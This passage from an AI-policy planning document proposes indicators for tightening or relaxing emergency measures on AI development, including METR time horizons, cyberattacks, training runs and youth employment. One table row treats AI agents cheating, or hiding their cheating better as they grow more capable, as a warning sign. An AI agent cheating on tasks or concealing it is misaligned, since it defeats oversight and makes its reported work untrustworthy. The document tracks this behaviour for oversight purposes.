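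Public measurements can't yet show whether anyone has slowed down. Companies have continued to release stronger models since September, but they began work on most of these before the calls to slow down. To judge whether the leaders meant it, planners should watch how fast models improve in 2027 and whether the companies lobby for or against the speed limit.

### Indicators to watch

A plan should also include criteria for relaxing its measures. Otherwise emergency measures stay in place after the reason for them has gone, and people become less willing to accept the next ones. Planners should require evidence over a longer period to relax a measure than to tighten it, because a few months with little visible progress are common even when progress is fast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon should grow about tenfold in a year, so a year with less than one doubling would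 be hard to explain as chance. Before treating such a year as evidence of a slowdown, planners would have to check that the test still had harder tasks left.

Planners should relax only trajectory-dependent measures in this way, not robust ones.

| Indicator | Tighten the plan if | Relax it if |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | AI completes month-long tasks, or the doubling time falls below three months | The horizon less than doubles in a year |
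| Pace of progress inside AI companies | Outside evaluators find it has more than doubled at several companies | It returns to the old rate although AI does most of the research |
| Successful cyberattacks | Attackers regularly break into organisations that follow good practice | Break-ins fall for a year while attempts continue |
| Gap between open models and the best closed ones | It shrinks to a few months, leaving defenders less time to prepare | It grows to more than a year |
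| Cheating by AI agents | Agents cheat more, or hide it better, as they become more capable | Cheating stays rare for a year in real use, so agents can have more independence |
| Large training runs | Developers start much larger runs after big gains from the last ones | Developers cancel runs because the last ones brought little improvement, and not because money ran out |
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs | The gap with other jobs widens and spreads to older workers | The gap closes while companies use AI more |
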